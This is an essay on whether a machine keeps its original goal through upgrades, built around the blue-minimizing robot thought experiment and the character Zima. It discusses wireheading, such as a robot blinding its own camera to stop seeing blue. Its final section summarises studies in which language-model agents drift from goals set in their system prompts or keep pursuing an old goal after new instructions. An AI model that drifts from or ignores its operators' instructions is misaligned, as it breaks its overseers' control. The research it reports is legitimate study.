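*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Scott Alexander, 2011) is a thought experiment about a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. The robot moves forward a set distance, sweeps the camera around, and averages the red, green and blue values of the image. If the blue value passes a threshold, it stops, fires at whatever is blue, and moves on. Although this is its whole program, anyone watching would say that the robot exists to get rid of blue things. Perhaps surgeons use it to destroy cancer cells marked with blue dye.

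If the robot enters a room where a gray projector casts a hologram of a blue object five metres in front of itself, the robot ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, and it does the same on every later visit. A machine with the goal of reducing the amount of blue in the world would destroy the projector. Teaching the robot how holograms work wouldn't help, because nothing in its program uses that knowledge.

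Next, someone fits a lens over the camera that reverses colors, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot doesn't resist unless the person is wearing blue, and afterwards it shoots yellow things and leaves blue ones alone. Alexander compares adding clauses about holograms and the camera's current state to save the idea of a goal to overfitting a curve. He concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". The people who commissioned it may have wanted to destroy something blue, but they didn't put that goal into the code.

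The same test works on a pool cleaner. Suppose it rolls forward until it touches a wall, turns, follows the wall for a while and sets off again, with its brush spinning the whole time. If a hose were pouring mud into the pool, a machine that wanted clean tiles would have a reason to block the hose, but this one would keep scrubbing. If someone soaked its brush in grease, it would smear every tile it passed, and it would scrub a spotless pool the same way it scrubs a filthy one. Adding a dirt sensor doesn't change much, because a machine that stops when its sensor reads "clean" will also stop in a dirty pool if tape covers the sensor.

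So the first machine probably had a behavior but no goal, and its maker was the one who wanted a clean pool. A later version may have had a goal. In the film, according to Robinson, the upgraded robot devised new ways of cleaning. To choose between them, it would need some way to tell which worked better. A robot like that might well notice the grease. But if the goal first appeared in an upgraded machine, Zima goes back too far to recover it, because he takes himself apart until he is the original cleaner again.

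### The clever module

Alexander's next version of the robot fits Zima even better. It has a side module with human-level intelligence that can't read the robot's code and learns about itself only by watching what it does. The module decides that it is on a "holy quest" to rid the world of blue. Once the lens is on, it is horrified to find itself shooting yellow things and wonders why it can no longer bring itself to destroy blue ones.

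Zima's powerful mind grew up around a simple machine, and he talks about a quest. He says of the early days in the pool, "It was all I knew, all I needed to know", a line that the Gallatin School essay quotes from the film. But the original machine could barely steer, and it didn't know about cleaning in anything like the way Zima does. He seems to be describing how its existence looks to his much cleverer mind, and he may be reading a purpose into a routine.

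Alexander's verdict depends partly on how the robot got its program. If engineers had trained the robot by rewarding it for destroying blue things, instead of writing a rule about blue, it would be fair to call it a blue-minimizer, though a badly designed one. The engineers could also design it to improve its understanding of its own goal. It might notice that most of the blue cells are cancerous, that the dye has missed some tumors and stained some healthy tissue, and that it gets less reward when it fires too hard. From this, and from the fact that a surgical team built it, it could infer that the reward was a rough stand-in for destroying cancer. It could then hold back when the two conflicted and ask its programmers what they meant. An ordinary trained robot wouldn't do this, because it has no reason to consider what its reward was for.

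If someone had built the pool cleaner this way, its origins would matter to what it should do now, but they don't point clearly to scrubbing. In the printed story, the inventor uses the machine "time and again" as a test-bed, so for much of its early life its purpose was at least partly to receive improvements. A Zima who wanted to honor that purpose would be unlikely to remove them all.

Commenters under Alexander's post discuss a robot that does plan ahead but pictures the world as a flat grid of colored cells. They ask what it "actually wants", given that the world is nothing like that. One answers that the robot certainly doesn't care about the question, but humans do because they have extra mental structure that lets them consider it. The pool cleaner had no such structure. Zima has plenty, so he can decide what the pool cleaner's work should mean to him, but his decision doesn't show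 that the work meant anything to the machine.

### What Zima might want

Even if the first machine had no goal, Zima wants something when he gets into the water. The plot offers some support for four possible things he wants: clean tiles, the sight of blue, pleasure in a task done well, and being what he once was.

The most obvious goal is clean tiles. In the film, Zima starts scrubbing at once and calls the task "well done", which suggests that he cares how it turns out. However, the pool hardly needs him, and in the tile-counting example he would get more tiles cleaned by staying clever. The opening of the printed story supports this goal even less, because nothing in it suggests that Reynolds' swimmer is scrubbing.

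The sight of blue explains the murals much better. It also fits the man in Reynolds' anecdote who searched for a color he had glimpsed as a child. But Zima had already surrounded himself with huge amounts of this blue, and it didn't satisfy him. He could also have enjoyed the tiles from beside the pool. And the robot's color vision was an upgrade, so if Zima removed every upgrade, he would no longer see the blue.

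Pleasure is the goal with the best direct evidence, because Zima names it as what he hopes to get from the task. Show Snob writes that he can "once again" take this pleasure, which assumes that he used to. But a machine with barely enough intelligence to steer probably enjoyed nothing, and Zima has to leave some of his later mind running to enjoy the work now. So if he wants pleasure, he wants something the first machine probably never had.

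Wanting pleasure raises the question of wireheading, in which a machine gets the signal of success without succeeding. Alexander's commenters point out that if the robot's goal is to have less blue in its own picture of the world, it can alter its camera instead of shooting blue things. One commenter expects it to find a mirror and laser its own camera, so that it never sees a blue pixel again.

Zima isn't wireheading, because his brush really does pass over the tiles. If his pleasure is supposed to track cleaning, it does. A wireheaded Zima would feel he had done his job well while he lay at the bottom of the pool and algae grew over him.

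The way Zima becomes satisfied is still somewhat suspicious, because he switches off the mind that judges his art and finds it soulless. If his satisfaction was supposed to depend on whether his art was any good, this looks a lot like disabling the check. But according to This Is Barry, a site that explains films, he says before he enters the pool that he at last understands what he was seeking through his art. If he is right, his critical mind has no objections left, and he isn't switching it off to escape bad news.

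The ending seems closer to taking an easier job than to wireheading, because Zima picks a task he can hardly fail at and then does it. It would look more like wireheading if his brush wore out and he went on enjoying himself while the tiles turned green, since his pleasure would no longer have anything to do with the task. A machine that simple might not be able to tell that this had happened.

The remaining candidate, being what he once was, explains the most, including why Zima needs *this* pool, when any pool would do for cleaning, and why he gets in himself. It also gives him a reason to take himself apart, which wanting clean tiles or blue surroundings doesn't. A pool cleaner is also much easier to understand than the artist, who tells the reporter in the film that even he sometimes finds it difficult to understand what he has become.

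Zima doesn't fully become the pool cleaner again, since he keeps enough of his mind to appreciate his surroundings, and Reynolds' swimmer still has a human shape. The more serious problem is that the first machine can't have had the goal of becoming the pool cleaner again, because it had no earlier self to miss. Only a much later machine could have formed that goal. Of the candidate goals, this one best explains what Zima does but fits worst with the idea that he kept his original goal.

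### Would an early goal have lasted?

Perhaps one of the upgraded robots came to want clean tiles for their own sake. That goal would then have had to survive a lot of rebuilding, because Reynolds imagined the machine passing between owners for centuries.

A mind can be very capable without having one fixed goal that all its reasoning serves. People think about what to want with much the same faculties they use to think about everything else, and someone who takes up painting for the money may end up painting for its own sake. A machine might have a simple, unchanging part that scores outcomes, while the parts around it become more capable, develop their own drives and find ways to work around it. The wish for clean tiles could then remain somewhere inside Zima while he paints, but have almost no influence on what he does.

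The best reply is that such a mind might acquire a fixed goal late in its development, because once it has worked out what it cares about most, it has Bostrom's reason to protect that. Zima's history looks quite like this. He changes direction for most of his life, settles on the pool, and then makes sure he can't change again. But on this account, the goal he makes permanent is his own late choice, and it resembles the first machine's work only because he modeled it on that work.

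In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 LessWrong post on the same question, lumpenspace accepts that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it and that very strange minds are possible. But lumpenspace denies that we should expect a mind that reflects on itself and keeps improving to remain bound to a "semantically thin" goal it picked up early on, such as making paperclips.

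One reason is that a goal like making paperclips depends on a crude everyday category, and the mind has to work out again what counts as a paperclip each time its understanding of physics changes. Rivals that simply value becoming more capable don't have to do this, so over time they should win. The other reason is that simple drives tend to grow when a clever mind acts on them. In lumpenspace's example, an urge to explore the next valley becomes a project to map the oldest light in the universe.

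Zima's career up to the last day could almost illustrate this second point. The blue of a pool tile becomes a square on a canvas, then a mural, then something the size of a planet. Then he reverses the process, which lumpenspace's argument wouldn't predict. Even setting aside that Zima is fictional, this is a weak counterexample, because the argument about cost concerns competition and nobody is competing with Zima for the pool.

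The argument also doesn't refute Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is about what minds are possible, not which ones tend to win. The objection to Totschnig applies here too, since a mind that learns where its goal came from may still care about it, as people do with desires they know evolution gave them. lumpenspace's case therefore rests mostly on selection, and one commenter questions even that, because ants do extremely well by being finely adapted to their surroundings. lumpenspace replies that ants aren't competing with us for control, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Both points apply to a pool cleaner, which can do perfectly well without much intelligence as long as nobody drains the pool.

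lumpenspace takes more seriously the possibility that a machine with a stupid goal wins once and then freezes everything in place. The reply is that staying in control forever is itself a hard problem, since the machine would have to repair itself and watch for threats it can't fully predict. Zima needs to control only one pool, but he still gives up the intelligence he would need to do his own repairs. lumpenspace also lists observations that would count against the essay's view. One is that models keep to their literal training targets as they become more capable, even when their understanding of the world changes a lot.

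### Goal drift in language models

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured something related in language models that act as agents. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a run, gave each model a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it held. News reports and emails from stakeholders then pushed it toward a competing goal, such as profit, without directly telling it to switch. The researchers ran each test with 20 random seeds and measured how far the share of its budget that the model invested in line with its goal fell below the share it invested that way without this pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 percent gave a drift score of 0.2, out of a maximum of 1.

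When the prompt simply stated the goal, models told to maximize profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling a model that this was its only goal greatly reduced the drift.

Another of their tests is more like Zima's career. They prompted the model to pursue profit for a while as a means of cutting emissions, then to return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a target. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a detour of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying the right stocks in all 240 runs, even after detours of 64 steps, though in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell the old ones. In general, the models were worse at selling what they had bought during the detour than at buying the right stocks afterward.

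The length of the detour didn't seem to be the main cause of the drift. When the researchers replaced the detour with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the messages to the model but replaced its replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests the models were copying the pattern of their own past behavior, although most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

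Arike and colleagues studied drift during a single task, where the goal is a sentence in the prompt and the model doesn't change. Zima's owners changed the machine itself, so his case is closer to the question of whether a goal survives retraining. The researchers didn't test that, and they point out that goals a model acquires in training might behave differently.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, came a little closer by changing the model partway through. They first repeated the pressure test on newer models, which showed essentially no drift over 30 steps, while GPT-4o mini still drifted. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several kept drifting, including Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the hardest takeover, after a 32-step detour, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to the assigned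 goal within ten steps. Most of the others identified the goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks. Results also varied a lot when the researchers moved from the fund to a simulated emergency room.

In another test, the researchers kept the same model but changed the goal in its system prompt after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The version of Claude that reasons before it acts usually switched to the new one.

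Companies have since released stronger models than any of these, so the scores matter less than how the drift passed between models. A more capable model inherited a record of what a simpler one had been doing, and often kept doing the same thing despite instructions to do otherwise. Zima also inherited a record of a small machine going up and down a pool. That record could have led him back to the tiles even if the small machine never wanted anything.
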